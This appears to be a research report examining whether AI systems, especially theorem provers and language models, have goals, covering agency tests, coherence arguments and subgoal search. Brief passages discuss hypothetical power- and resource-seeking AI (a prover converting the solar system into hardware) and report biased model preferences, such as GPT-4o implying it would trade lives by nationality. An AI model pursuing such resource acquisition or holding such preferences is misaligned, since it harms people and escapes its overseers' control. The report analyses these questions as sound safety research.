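In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) object that Orseau and colleagues consider only what a system actually does. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe stops the water perfectly, so an observer could wrongly take it for an agent, but the rock wouldn't change if the pipe were wider. Kenton and colleagues therefore define agents, roughly, as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions affected the world differently.

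In their main example, a mouse stands between two squares, and the cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. The floor is icy, so the mouse reaches the square it aims for only 75 per cent of the time and otherwise slides to the other one. If it tries to go right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. If it tries to go left, the probability is 0.3. Left would become the better choice if the experimenters either moved the cheese so that it was usually on the left or made the ice so slippery that the mouse usually slid the wrong way. If the mouse learns of the change and switches, its choice depended on where the choice led.

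A thermostat fails this test. If someone replaces the heater with a cooler, the thermostat will still switch it on whenever the room is cold. The designers would have built it differently had they known about the cooler, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat and the process that created it, taken together, as an agent. They treat reinforcement learning the same way. The training process is an agent, but the policy it produces generally isn't, because a frozen policy won't adapt. AlphaGo's network, with its weights fixed, would presumably keep playing to surround territory even if the rules changed so that the smaller territory won.

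So the two tests give different results for the network. Kenton and colleagues' test is more useful here because this report uses "agent" to mean something that selects its outputs for their effects.

Neither of the two provers passes the test. If a change in the inference rules made short lemmas useless, the first would keep trying them, and the second would keep following its fixed network. A prover that tracked which kinds of lemma had helped, and adjusted its choices to match, would pass with respect to its own search. It still wouldn't have a goal in the outside world, because it would keep printing proofs even if a mathematician burned every one.

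This last result is less conclusive than it looks. The mouse's behaviour was informative only after it had learned about the change, and an ordinary prover has no way to learn about the fire. It would carry on whether it was indifferent to the fire or just unaware of it. Still, it is hard to see how the prover could have a goal involving mathematicians or fires if nothing in it can represent them. The test would work for a prover built on a language model, because it could read that its proofs were being burned.

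### Measuring how goal-directed a system is

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) replaces the yes-or-no verdict with a number, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). MEG measures how much better we can predict a system's choices by assuming it pursues a given utility function with some degree of skill than by assuming it is equally likely to choose any option.

To cover every degree of skill, MacDermott and colleagues take each level of expected utility that the system could reach, and find the policy that reaches it while being as random as possible otherwise. The definition is then

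MEG(π) = max over m of E[ Σ ( ln m(d | s) − ln(1/n) ) ]

- π is the system's actual policy, and E is the average over what happens when the system follows it.
- m is one of the maximally random policies just described.
- d is a decision, s is what the system knows when making it, and n is the number of options.
- Σ adds up the result over all the decisions.

Suppose a mouse sees a piece of cheese, which is equally likely to be on its left or right, and moves towards it with probability p. U is 1 if the mouse gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't. Each maximally random policy moves towards the cheese with some fixed probability, and the one that best predicts the mouse does so with probability p. The formula reduces to p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p) + ln 2.

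- For p = 0.5, this is −0.69 + 0.69 = 0.
- For p = 0.9, it is −0.09 − 0.23 + 0.69 = 0.37.
- For p = 1, it is 0 + 0.69 = 0.69, the highest possible score for one choice between two options.

A mouse that moves towards the cheese only one time in ten also scores 0.37, because avoiding cheese that reliably is no more likely to be an accident than finding it. Easy goals give low scores because more policies can do well without aiming at anything. When MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the target from one square to as many as four in a small grid with a cliff along one edge, the best policy's score fell for this reason.

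MEG avoids the all-or-nothing utility function only if the person measuring leaves the system's own actions out of U. If U includes those actions and there are enough utility functions to choose from, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, so MacDermott and colleagues see little point in measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it outputs.

The two provers now get different scores. Suppose each has to choose between two lemmas, only one of which leads to a proof, and the useful lemma is the shorter one half of the time. The prover that tries short lemmas first scores 0. The trained one picks the useful lemma nine times in ten and scores 0.37. Now suppose a mathematician publishes every theorem the trained prover proves. If U is defined by publication instead of proof, the prover still scores 0.37, as it would for anything else that happened exactly when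 there was a proof. MacDermott and colleagues describe MEG as a measure of evidence, and here the evidence is the same for the proof and its consequences. An experiment could separate proof from publication, because the prover would choose the same lemmas even if the mathematician started to publish only when it failed.

### Whether such measurements can be objective

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. On their view, a measurement shows only how well a formal model fits a system.

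One of Rajcic and Søgaard's examples is a mouse in a grid that has no cheese. Walking at random is as good a way of getting cheese there as any other, so they conclude that the definition makes any agent goal-directed towards whatever it can't affect. This argument is unconvincing, because MEG gives every behaviour in that grid a score of 0. They note that 0 is then the highest score available, but a score of 0 seems right for a situation that provides no evidence.

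Their point about how finely to describe a goal is better. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want this piece, any piece, or just an end to its hunger, and it may or may not have run if it could only eat the cheese later. Each possibility fits what the mouse did. Goals are even harder to identify when there are two mice. If one walks away from the cheese, it may be bluffing or have a poor sense of smell, and the other has to guess which. Modelling what each mouse thinks about the other quickly becomes too much to compute.

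Being able to identify a system's goals by looking inside it would be valuable for safety, since *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that good behaviour becomes a weaker sign of alignment as AI systems grow more capable. Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that this is possible. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, then trained other programs, called probes, to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. The probes did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that too many different sets of weights can realise the same goal for a probe to find it, but they allow that the probes may have been at fault. Running each network on a few examples would probably have shown which task it had learned.

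The argument about description has a fairly good reply. An experimenter who wants to know whether the mouse is after this piece of cheese or any piece can add a second piece closer to the mouse. There will always be further possibilities to test, just as there are always more curves that fit a set of points, but that doesn't make every curve equally good. The difficulty of modelling two mice makes the answer hard to find but doesn't show that no answer exists.

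A measurement still depends on choices about what to measure. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues that this is true of agency in general because we have to make choices such as where a system ends and its environment begins, and it calls these choices arbitrary. Speed also depends on a frame of reference. A passenger walking down a train moves at one speed relative to the seats and another relative to the track, but people who agree on the frame will agree on the speed. Similarly, Kenton and colleagues' verdict on the thermostat depends on whether we include its designers, but once we have decided that, the answer no longer depends on our choice. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the measures can be useful if researchers state their assumptions, so the remaining disagreement is partly about the word "objective".

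The philosopher Christian List takes a more realist view in *Can AI systems have free will?* (2025). He defines an intentional agent as something that can act in a goal-directed way on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires. Beliefs represent how things are, and desires represent a state to be reached or rank such states. For List, the success of the intentional stance is evidence that a system is an agent but doesn't make it one, just as a driving licence is evidence that someone can drive. Some people with a licence can't drive, and the stance may likewise succeed with a system that isn't an agent. AlphaGo's network may be an example, because "it wants to win" explains its moves very well although much of the aiming took place in training.

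A theorem prover could meet List's definition in a small way, with its axioms as beliefs and the formula still to be proved as a desire. List allows for this when he writes that agency can be rich or narrow. Six traits listed by the AI researcher Richard Ngo help show how narrow the prover's agency would be: self-awareness, planning, consequentialism (choosing plans by their outcomes), scale (taking account of effects far away or long afterwards), coherence and flexibility. Kenton and colleagues regard these traits as describing a much stronger kind of agency than the one they define.

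A good prover plans, sometimes over thousands of steps. It judges its plans by whether they lead to a proof, it doesn't work against itself, and it may be flexible about which lemmas it tries. But it doesn't need any idea of itself as part of the world, or any concern for what happens after the proof is finished. The prover that turns the solar system into computing hardware would need both.

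## Coherence: whether consistent preferences imply pursuit of outcomes

Some utility function fits any behaviour, so we learn almost nothing about what a theorem prover pursues by finding one that fits it. Some writers have instead made coherence arguments, which start from the claim that a system whose preferences break certain consistency rules will accept losses it could have avoided. A capable system presumably won't accept such losses, so it must follow the rules, and a system that follows them acts as though it maximised expected utility. This sounds much like having goals, and it would apply to every capable system, however it was built.

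### The money pump

The simplest coherence argument is about circular preferences. In an example from AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), someone prefers an apple to a pear, a pear to a quince, and a quince to an apple. Suppose each preference is worth at least a cent to her. If she has an apple, she will pay a cent to swap it for a quince, a cent to swap the quince for a pear, and a cent to swap the pear for an apple. She then has an apple again and three cents less. A trader who repeats the cycle a hundred times makes three dollars. She could have spent that money on more fruit, so she is worse off by her own standards.

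Philosophers call this a money pump. It works only if there is a trader to make the offers, she takes each offer without thinking about the next one, and she regards the apple at the end as no different from the apple at the beginning.

### The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem

In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved the best-known theorem about consistent preferences. It concerns lotteries, which are options that lead to different outcomes with known probabilities. The theorem makes four assumptions, or axioms, about an agent's preferences:

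- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is exactly indifferent.
- Transitivity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
- Continuity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to it as B.
- Independence: if it prefers A to B, it also prefers a chance of A to the same chance of B, when whatever happens otherwise is the same.

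Preferences satisfy all four if and only if there is a utility function U such that the agent prefers lottery L to lottery M exactly when

E[U(L)] > E[U(M)],

where E is the probability-weighted average. The choice of zero and unit is free, as it is for a temperature scale, but everything else about U is fixed.

To see where utilities come from, suppose someone likes apples best, then pears, then quinces. We can set the utility of a quince at 0 and an apple at 1. By continuity, she values a pear the same as some gamble between an apple and a quince. If that gamble has a 70 per cent chance of the apple, the pear's utility is 0.7. We can now predict choices she has never faced. She will choose a pear over a coin toss between an apple and a quince, since 0.7 is more than 0.5. She will prefer a 40 per cent chance of an apple to a 50 per cent chance of a pear, with a quince otherwise in both cases,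 since 0.4 is more than 0.35.

Shah describes the theorem as a way of summarising choices. With ten outcomes there are 45 pairs, and we could list what the agent picks from each. If its preferences are transitive, a ranking of the ten is enough. Adding lotteries makes the list of pairs infinite, but by the theorem ten numbers are still enough. The theorem doesn't determine which outcomes get the high numbers.

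Nor does the theorem mention losses or traders. The money pump is a separate argument, meant to show why an agent ought to satisfy one of the axioms, transitivity. Putting the two together gives the following argument:

1. A capable system does not accept sure losses.
2. So its preferences satisfy the axioms.
3. So it acts as though it maximised the expected value of some utility function.
4. So it pursues goals.

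The theorem shows that preferences satisfying the axioms can be represented as maximizing expected utility. Money pumps and similar arguments are meant to show that an agent must satisfy the axioms to avoid losses. Neither shows that an agent that maximizes expected utility has goals.

### Yudkowsky's case and Shah's objection

Yudkowsky argued for coherence at length in the essay *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*. One of his examples is a hospital that spends money to save lives. Suppose, using invented figures, that the hospital funds a treatment that costs $500,000 per life saved and turns down another that costs $100,000. Moving $500,000 from the first treatment to the second would save five people instead of one. A hospital trying to save as many people as possible must therefore put a consistent price on a life, even if its staff dislike thinking in those terms.

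The hospital example assumes from the start that the goal is to save lives, as Yudkowsky acknowledges. He grants that logic can't show that all apples have equal value, because someone may prefer particular apples. He claims that once you have said what you want, and you never needlessly trade away something you want, others can view you as assigning consistent utilities.

Shah objects that the theorem doesn't limit what can count as an outcome. If outcomes are whole histories of the world, even the twitching robot's preference for its own twitches is consistent, and no trader can exploit the robot. Grace makes the same point with a more ordinary example. Someone who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home has spent money to end up where she started, but the airline hasn't exploited her, because she wanted to visit Paris.

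The philosopher James Dreier had made much the same point in the 1990s. Suppose someone chooses X over Y, then Y over Z, then Z over X. We can't conclude from her behaviour alone that her preferences are circular, because the X she first chose and the X she later refused may differ in some way that matters to her. Dreier's solution was to ask her. This works for a person who answers honestly, but it is less clear how to ask a robot.

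Shah also imagines a world without chance, in which an AI can predict everything exactly. The AI would not need probabilities, so the theorem would require roughly only that its choices be transitive, meaning that if it chooses A over B and B over C, it chooses A over C. An AI could presumably be just as dangerous in such a world. Anyone who thinks the theorem shows that AI is dangerous would therefore have to infer human extinction from transitivity, which is plainly too weak to support that conclusion.

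One reply is to let utility depend only on the state of the world at a given moment, with no record of what the system did. The robot then can't prefer twitching for its own sake. But this also excludes many sensible preferences, such as wanting to visit Paris and come home, and the theorem doesn't imply that an AI's preferences will be about momentary states. Shah answers that there may well be reasons to expect an AI to care about states of the world, but then those reasons support the conclusion, not the theorem.

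A reviewer of Shah's post thought Shah had misread Yudkowsky. In the reviewer's view, Yudkowsky meant only that if a system pursues goals, expected utility is the right way to model it. Shah accepts that weaker claim, but wrote that readers had been taking away the stronger one and that he would have found the correction useful two years earlier.

### Grace's reply: coherence as a force

In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Grace (2021) agrees that a coherent agent could logically pursue nothing recognisable as a goal, but argues that what matters is how likely this is. Coherence could make goal-directed behaviour much more common without making any behaviour impossible.

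Grace argues that coherence can affect the probabilities even though every system looks coherent under some utility function, because that function may not match what the system actually wants. Suppose an assistant program agrees to a gym membership for you at $5 a week, upgrades to $7 to add morning classes, then accepts $1 off for using the gym only in the evening. You now pay $6 for something no better than the $5 membership. An observer could make these choices look coherent by supposing that the program enjoys talking to the gym's sales bot. But if it actually wants you to have both a good membership and your money, and weighs the two differently from one offer to the next, it has a reason by its own standards to change.

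Grace compares this to two parked cars with a couple in each. One couple is happy to sit there. The second couple is stuck because one partner wants to climb a mountain and the other wants to swim in the sea. Neither car is moving, but the second will probably drive off once the couple settle their argument. In the same way, conflict inside a system can lead it to change its behaviour in a way that an observer wouldn't have predicted from what it had done so far.

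Grace then argues that the change will usually be towards goals. A creature that trades a red ball for anywhere between ten and fifteen blue ones will probably settle on a fixed rate, such as twelve, and is very unlikely to end up wanting one particular sequence of trades for its own sake. With a fixed rate it wastes less and so gets more of what it already wanted, just as a company gets more done under one chief executive than under three who keep reversing each other's plans. Preferences that are merely odd do not face this pressure to change, so a creature can go on for ever giving fifteen blue balls for a red one on Tuesdays and ten on other days.

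It is unclear how strong this force is. An AI Impacts page, written mainly by Grace, lists the conditions under which a system will reform itself. The system must be able to detect the inconsistency and change its own preferences, and the likely losses must be large enough to justify the effort. It must also respond by changing its preferences, rather than by concluding that losing money must be good because each of the trades was. People often fail to meet these conditions. In a puzzle by the economist Maurice Allais, most people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with an 89 per cent chance of $1 million, a 10 per cent chance of $5 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. Yet most also prefer a 10 per cent chance of $5 million to an 11 per cent chance of $1 million. The second choice is the first with an 89 per cent chance of $1 million removed from both options, so this pair of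 preferences violates the independence axiom. Grace notes that humans still make inconsistent choices like these after existing for hundreds of thousands of years.

### Ngo's and Shah's answers

Richard Ngo replied under Grace's post that nobody has explained what it means for a real system to have preferences apart from its behaviour. Grace had suggested in a footnote that a preference might be whatever tends to favour certain outcomes across various circumstances, and Ngo pointed out that this again defines preferences by behaviour. He compared utility to the health points of a video game character, who dies when the points reach zero. One could prove theorems about health points, and real people also die if they suffer enough damage, but it doesn't follow that people have health points.

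Daniel Kokotajlo, another AI researcher, answered that health points would be a wonderful discovery if they helped doctors decide whom to treat first. Ngo agreed, but said he wouldn't want anyone to design an artificial liver by trying to give it as many health points as possible. The same seems true of utilities. An economist can use them to summarise how people shop, but an engineer can't use them to work out which parts of a neural network to look at. Grace's argument requires us to identify the parts inside the system, as we can with the two people who disagree in the parked car, because the force she describes acts on those parts.

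Shah replied that Grace had argued against a claim he didn't make. He said the argument "goes through fine" if we assume that a system cares about something fairly simple. He objected to the inference that a system must care about something because it is intelligent. He thought it plausible that a superintelligent expert system, a program that applies stored expertise to questions, wouldn't care about anything, and questionable whether the language model GPT-3 did.

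Grace and Shah then largely agreed. Grace distinguished between having goals weakly, with some sort of drive towards something at least sometimes, and having them strongly, by pursuing outcomes consistently and effectively. Grace said that coherence pushes systems from weak goals to strong ones, but that this force "probably doesn't exist" for a system with no goals at all. Shah said he had been questioning the step from being intelligent to having even weak goals.

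### Whether avoiding losses requires a utility function

The agreement between Grace and Shah doesn't address the earlier part of the argument, which the philosopher Elliott Thornley attacked in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023). A strategy is dominated if another available strategy would do at least as well in every case and better in some. People often cite a group of theorems, including von Neumann and Morgenstern's, as proof that an agent will pursue dominated strategies unless it can be represented as maximising expected utility. According to Thornley, none of them proves this.

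Thornley's main target is completeness. Suppose an agent has no preference between a job in Paris and a job in Rome, and still has none when the Paris salary rises by a dollar. It can't be exactly indifferent between the two original jobs, because then it would prefer Paris with the extra dollar. It has no ranking of them, which violates the completeness axiom. A trader might try to exploit this. The agent starts with Paris plus a dollar, accepts a swap for Rome, then accepts a swap for Paris without the dollar, losing a dollar and getting nothing in return.

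But the agent can avoid this by never choosing an option that it likes less than one it has already turned down. After trading Paris plus a dollar for Rome, it will refuse to trade Rome for plain Paris. The trader gets nothing, and the agent still has no ranking of the two cities, so no single utility function represents its preferences.

The rule makes the agent's choices depend on its past. *Coherent decisions* gives no reason to think that this is a loss in itself, but it may have a drawback. In *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*, one speaker says that competition stops traders from pumping resources out of real systems, but gives those systems no similarly strong reason to avoid preferences that depend on the path taken. The other speaker replies that a system with such preferences will pass up free gains. For example, a couple might consider two deals that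 either partner can veto. One would gain her $300 and cost him $100, and the other would do the reverse. If they consider the deals separately, they veto both and lose nothing, but taking both would have left each of them $200 better off. A system capable enough to notice this would probably find a way to take both. That gives it a reason to fill in at least some of the gaps in its preferences, but this argument is different from the one about sure losses.

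A commenter on Thornley's post objected that Thornley needs stronger arguments against completeness itself, and against other ways of showing that violating it leads to losses. The first demand seems to reverse the burden of proof, since Thornley only needs to show that an agent can have gaps in its preferences without being exploited, not that those gaps are rational.

Adam Bales, also a philosopher, examined the argument's starting point in *Will AI avoid exploitation?* (2023). He concludes that the simple argument from avoiding exploitation to expected utility fails, although he thinks its failure teaches us something about how to model advanced AI. One difficulty is that an exploitable agent loses nothing unless someone actually exploits it. A reader of Grace's post pointed out that an agent can respond to those who do by blocking the particular money pump they use. For example, a shopper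 with circular tastes could refuse to trade with the same person more than twice in a day. That is much less work than putting every preference in order, and it removes most of the pressure to do so.

### The return of the argument in 2026

In 2026 Yudkowsky returned to the dispute in a comment under Shah's post, asking whether the objection was really as bad as it looked to him. He argued that an AI that preferred apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples would trade in circles, and that reinforcement learning based on later outcomes would penalize this behavior. He said natural selection did the same to animals, which is why they mostly behave as though they ranked their desires. An AI could in theory prefer histories full of circular trades, but he argued that training would "crush out" that preference too.

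Another commenter replied that the case for danger needs two parts. The first is that outcomes are what matter to the system, and the second is that a highly competent system of this kind will seek power and resources. The commenter wrote that training on outcomes, which developers already do, is a perfectly good argument for the first part, but that this argument has to be stated because no amount of consistency implies that outcomes matter to the system. The commenter's example was a school class with a pretend stock market. The pupils don't care about pretend money and just want the prices to show their favourite funny numbers, so they leave many easy profits untaken.

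One objection is that pupils who trade inconsistently would soon run out of money, and whoever happened to trade consistently would come to dominate the market. This objection correctly shows that selection can produce consistent traders even if nobody set out to be one. But it works because pupils who run out of money can no longer influence prices, so the market is still selecting for an outcome. If the teacher topped up everyone's account each morning, the inconsistent trading could continue all term.

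The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes lists three possible reasons to expect AIs that care about outcomes, which he calls the external competition, internal competition and training arguments. He regards all three as "directionally valid". Each depends on facts about the world in which people build the system. Yudkowsky's 2026 argument also depends on such facts, which makes it stronger, but it can't show that intelligence as such requires goals. Which outcomes the training grades also matters. If a theorem prover's training rewards it only for proofs that pass a checker, the training will penalise going round in circles during the search, but not indifference to what happens after the proof is printed.

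### How coherent language models are

Mantas Mazeika and colleagues tested the preferences of language models in *Utility Engineering* (2025). They wrote descriptions of 500 outcomes, such as receiving a sum of money or saving a life, and asked models again and again which of two they preferred. They then fitted a utility to each outcome, with some random variation to allow for changeable answers:

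P(x chosen over y) = Φ( (μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²) )

Here μ is an outcome's average utility, σ is how much its utility varies from one occasion to the next, and Φ turns the result into a probability using the bell curve. If x's average utility is 1 higher than y's and both have a σ of 1, the model should choose x about 76 per cent of the time.

The formula fitted more capable models better. In the largest models, preferences were circular in fewer than 1 per cent of the sampled sets of three outcomes. Random answers would be circular a quarter of the time, since two of the eight ways to answer three pairwise questions are circular. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open-ended questions instead, the largest models picked the outcome with the highest fitted utility somewhat more than 60 per cent of the time. Some of the preferences were disturbing. For example, GPT-4o's answers implied that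 it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

These results are good evidence of consistency but weaker evidence of goals. A program that always chose the description that came first alphabetically would also never produce circular preferences. The open-ended questions are more informative because the model had to come up with the preferred outcome itself, though it still only had to write an answer.

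There is also some doubt about what the questions measure. Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell argue in *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) that small changes to the format of a survey can greatly change the values a model seems to have, so narrow experiments can be misleading. Forced choices are a particular problem because, when a model can't say that two lives matter equally, a slight leaning towards one word can look like a moral view. Forced choices also assume completeness, so they can't easily distinguish a model with gaps in its preferences, like Thornley's job seeker, from one that is exactly indifferent.

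Alexander Hägele and colleagues looked at what models do instead of what they say they prefer. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) asks whether models fail by consistently pursuing the wrong thing or by behaving erratically. Hägele and colleagues gave a model the same task many times and divided its error into bias, the part that is the same every time, and variance, the part that changes from one attempt to the next. Incoherence is the share that comes from variance:

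incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance)

Suppose the right answer is 100. A model that always outputs 110 has a squared error of 100, all from bias, so its incoherence is 0. A model that outputs 90 half the time and 110 the other half has the same average squared error, but all of it comes from variance because the outputs average 100, so its incoherence is 1. If a model outputs 100 and 120 equally often, bias and variance contribute 100 each and its incoherence is 0.5.

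The tasks included multiple-choice science questions and software repairs, and the models included Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini, both from 2025. On every task, a model's failures were more incoherent the longer it spent reasoning or acting. The effect of size was mixed. In several settings larger models were more incoherent than smaller ones, although they made fewer mistakes overall. Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate an optimiser, a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the networks grew, their bias fell faster than their variance, which suggests that they learned the correct objective before they learned to pursue it consistently.

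These results are compatible with Mazeika and colleagues', because the two papers use "coherent" for different things. A model can have consistent preferences and still fail at a task in a different way each time. That kind of incoherence matters more to the claim that capable systems pursue outcomes, since a system that pursues an outcome over a long task has to correct its own errors as it goes. The models of 2025 corrected their errors less well the longer they worked. More recent systems complete much longer tasks, so their errors can't pile up in the same way. But this doesn't show that their remaining failures are more consistent, because *The Hot Mess of AI* measures the make-up of a model's failures, not how often it fails.

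### A reasoner that is never offered a trade

A pure reasoner answers questions and has nothing to exchange, so it can't lose anything to a money pump. AI Impacts says that coherence arguments don't apply to it at all if it has no preferences that its choices could thwart. Shah describes an extreme case, a system that knows how the world will develop and how to change it, but whose knowledge doesn't influence what it does. He agrees that nobody would build such a system. A reasoner whose knowledge influences only its answers is much more likely to be built, and the theorem implies no more about its goals than about those of Shah's system.

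Its beliefs still have to be consistent, and the usual argument for this also involves a trader. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60 per cent chance of rain tomorrow and a 60 per cent chance of no rain. It should be willing to pay the trader 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains, and 60 cents for another worth $1 if it doesn't. The two tickets cost $1.20 and only one of them will pay out, so the forecaster loses 20 cents whatever the weather.

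A forecaster that never bets doesn't lose the 20 cents, but its inconsistent forecasts are still worse than consistent ones could be. A common scoring method adds up the squared distances between the forecasts and the truth, counting what happened as 1 and what didn't as 0, so lower scores are better. The inconsistent forecasts score 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52 in either weather, while giving each possibility 50 per cent scores 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50. The statistician Bruno de Finetti proved that, under this method, for any inconsistent set of probabilities there is a consistent set that scores better whatever happens. So a reasoner or its makers can have good reason to make its beliefs consistent without having any preference about the weather.

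The only resource a pure reasoner uses is computing time, and inconsistent preferences can waste it. Suppose a theorem prover ranks lemma A above B, B above C and C above A, and switches whenever it finds a lemma it ranks above the current one. It will switch forever and prove nothing, which is a money pump without a trader. Its designers would want to remove the cycle, and a prover that could inspect its own search might do so itself. This requires a consistent order in which to try lemmas. Trying the shortest first is one such order, because a chain of ever shorter lemmas can't return to its starting point, and a prover can follow it without comparing the results of its choices.

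## Subgoals: what theorem provers do when they search for a proof

A prover can select lemmas without comparing results by trying them in a fixed order, such as shortest first. But many provers, though not all, also generate subgoals, which are statements they try to prove only because the proof of something else needs them. A program that works towards one thing for the sake of another may have goals in a fairly full sense, depending on how its search works.

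### The first problem solvers

Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw wrote the Logic Theorist in 1955 and 1956. It proved theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell's attempt to derive mathematics from logic. The program worked backwards from the theorem it had to prove. Its simplest method was to look for an axiom or earlier theorem that could be turned into that theorem by substitution. One axiom, for example, is "if p or p, then p". Replacing p with "not p" gives "if not p or not p, then not p". In *Principia*, "not p or q" is another way to write "p implies q", so the result is the theorem "if p implies not p, then not p".

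When substitution failed, the program looked for a known theorem of the form "if A then B", where B was the statement to be proved. It then put A on a list of subproblems, because a proof of A would complete the proof of B. It proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in the book's second chapter this way. Newell, Shaw and Simon compared the program with a procedure that has no subproblems and generates every possible proof from the axioms, starting with the shortest. They called this procedure the British Museum algorithm and judged it far too slow to be useful.

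The same three then wrote the General Problem Solver, which used a method called means-ends analysis. The program compares its current situation with the goal, picks out a difference, and uses a table to find an operation that reduces that kind of difference. If it can't apply the operation yet, its next subgoal is to reach a situation where it can. Suppose it has to turn "R and (if not P then Q)" into "(Q or P) and R". The two main parts are in the wrong order, so it swaps them. The bracket contains "if" where the target has "or", so it replaces the bracket with "P or Q", which means the same. Then it swaps P and Q.

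Newell and Simon explained the method with an everyday problem. A parent wants to take his son to nursery school. The difference between where the son is and where he needs to be is distance. The parent's car could reduce it, but the car needs a new battery. Getting a battery becomes a subgoal, which leads to telephoning a repair shop. The reasoning has the same form as in the logic problem, although the parent is trying to change where his son is and the program is only rearranging symbols. So we can't tell from subgoals alone whether a system is trying to change anything in the world.

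### One knowledge base, two directions

*The Fox and the Crow*, a lecture in Blackson's course, includes a small family tree from a book by the logician Robert Kowalski. It contains six facts: Eve is the mother of Cain and of Abel, Adam is the father of Cain and of Abel, Cain is the father of Enoch, and Enoch is the father of Irad. There are also three rules:

- A mother is an ancestor of her child.
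- A father is an ancestor of his child.
- If one person is an ancestor of a second, and the second is an ancestor of a third, then the first is an ancestor of the third.

Suppose we ask whether Adam is an ancestor of Irad. Backward chaining starts from the question and replaces each goal with the conditions of a rule that would establish it. Leaving out attempts that fail at once, such as checking whether Adam is Irad's mother, the goals appear in this order:

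1. Adam is an ancestor of Irad.
2. Adam is an ancestor of someone, and that person is an ancestor of Irad.
3. Cain is an ancestor of Irad (because Adam is Cain's father).
4. Cain is an ancestor of someone, and that person is an ancestor of Irad.
5. Enoch is an ancestor of Irad (because Cain is Enoch's father).
6. Enoch is the father of Irad.

The last goal is one of the facts, so no goals remain and the answer is yes. If the program had tried Abel instead of Cain at the third step, the last rule would have kept producing the subgoal "Abel is an ancestor of someone" forever, even though Abel has no children here. Backward provers therefore usually limit how deep they search, return to an earlier choice when they hit the limit, and raise the limit if every choice fails.

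Forward chaining applies the rules to the facts instead. The first round gives six statements about ancestors, one for each parent-child pair. The second adds that Eve and Adam are ancestors of Enoch and that Cain is an ancestor of Irad. The third adds that Eve and Adam are ancestors of Irad. Nothing else follows, so the program stops with eleven statements, including the one we asked about. It never stored a statement that it still had to prove, and it would have produced the same eleven without a question.

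*The Fox and the Crow* nevertheless describes these rules as giving the program goals. On this view, once the program has the fact that Eve is Cain's mother, it acquires the goal of adding "Eve is an ancestor of Cain" to its beliefs, and immediately achieves it. But a goal that is achieved as soon as it appears can't guide any choice, and we could equally say that a falling stone always has the goal of being an inch lower.

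A better reason for caution about forward chaining is that a program can store goals among its facts. Another set of rules in the same lecture includes, roughly, "if the goal is to have an object, and you are not near it, add the goal of being near it". A program can run this rule forwards, just like the rules about ancestors, and it will build up a stack of subgoals. A forward reasoner therefore lacks subgoals only if nothing in its memory marks a statement as still to be achieved.

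### The same theorem with and without subgoals

Lean is a proof assistant, a program that checks proofs written in a formal language by people or by other programs. Here is a Lean proof that "p and q" implies "q and p":

```
example (p q : Prop) : p ∧ q → q ∧ p := by
  intro h
  constructor
  · exact h.right
  · exact h.left
```

The line `intro h` assumes "p and q" and names this assumption h, which leaves the goal "q and p". The command `constructor` splits that into two goals, q and p. The right half of h proves q, and the left half proves p. Lean displays the remaining goals after each line, so someone writing the proof sees one goal become two, then one, then none.

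The proof also fits into a single expression, `fun h => ⟨h.right, h.left⟩`, which swaps the two halves of h. Lean converts the longer version into an expression like this. Its kernel, the small program that decides whether a proof is correct, checks only the expression. The subgoals helped someone write the proof, but the finished proof doesn't contain them.

A saturation prover can prove the same theorem without any subgoals. It assumes the theorem is false and derives consequences until it reaches a contradiction. It works with clauses, which are single statements or lists of alternatives joined by "or". If "p and q" does not imply "q and p", then three clauses are true: "p", "q", and "not q or not p".

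In *A taxonomy of theorem-proving strategies*, Bonacina (1999) describes how the prover Otter chooses what to do next. Otter keeps one list of clauses that are waiting and another of clauses it has already used, and repeats the following loop:

1. Take the shortest clause from the waiting list.
2. Combine it with every clause on the used list.
3. Simplify the new clauses, discard any that add nothing, and put the rest on the waiting list.
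4. Move the chosen clause to the used list.

In our example, Otter would take "p" and then "q", which give nothing new together. It would then take "not q or not p" and combine it with "p" to get "not q", and with "q" to get "not p". Next it would take "not q", which contradicts "q", so the theorem is proved.

The prover doesn't treat the theorem as something to work towards. Bonacina explains that the negated theorem is just one more assumption, and that most provers of this kind treat the clauses that come from it like any others. The prover also can't tell during the search which clauses will end up in the proof. Our example never used "not p". Otter records which clauses each new clause came from, and when it finds a contradiction, it traces these records back and prints only the steps that led there. The printed proof therefore looks like a direct route to the theorem, even though the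 search wasn't directed towards it.

### Whether forward reasoners are a counterexample

Bonacina divides provers into two main classes. Subgoal-reduction provers work on one goal at a time and backtrack when they get stuck. Ordering-based provers, such as Otter, build up a set of clauses and never need to backtrack, because any new clause may contribute to some proof. They also use an ordering of clauses to delete redundant ones. For example, once a prover has "p", it can delete "p or r". Bonacina writes in the 2019 lecture slides *Overview of automated reasoning and ordering-based strategies* that reasoning is as much about ignoring what is redundant as about getting what is relevant.

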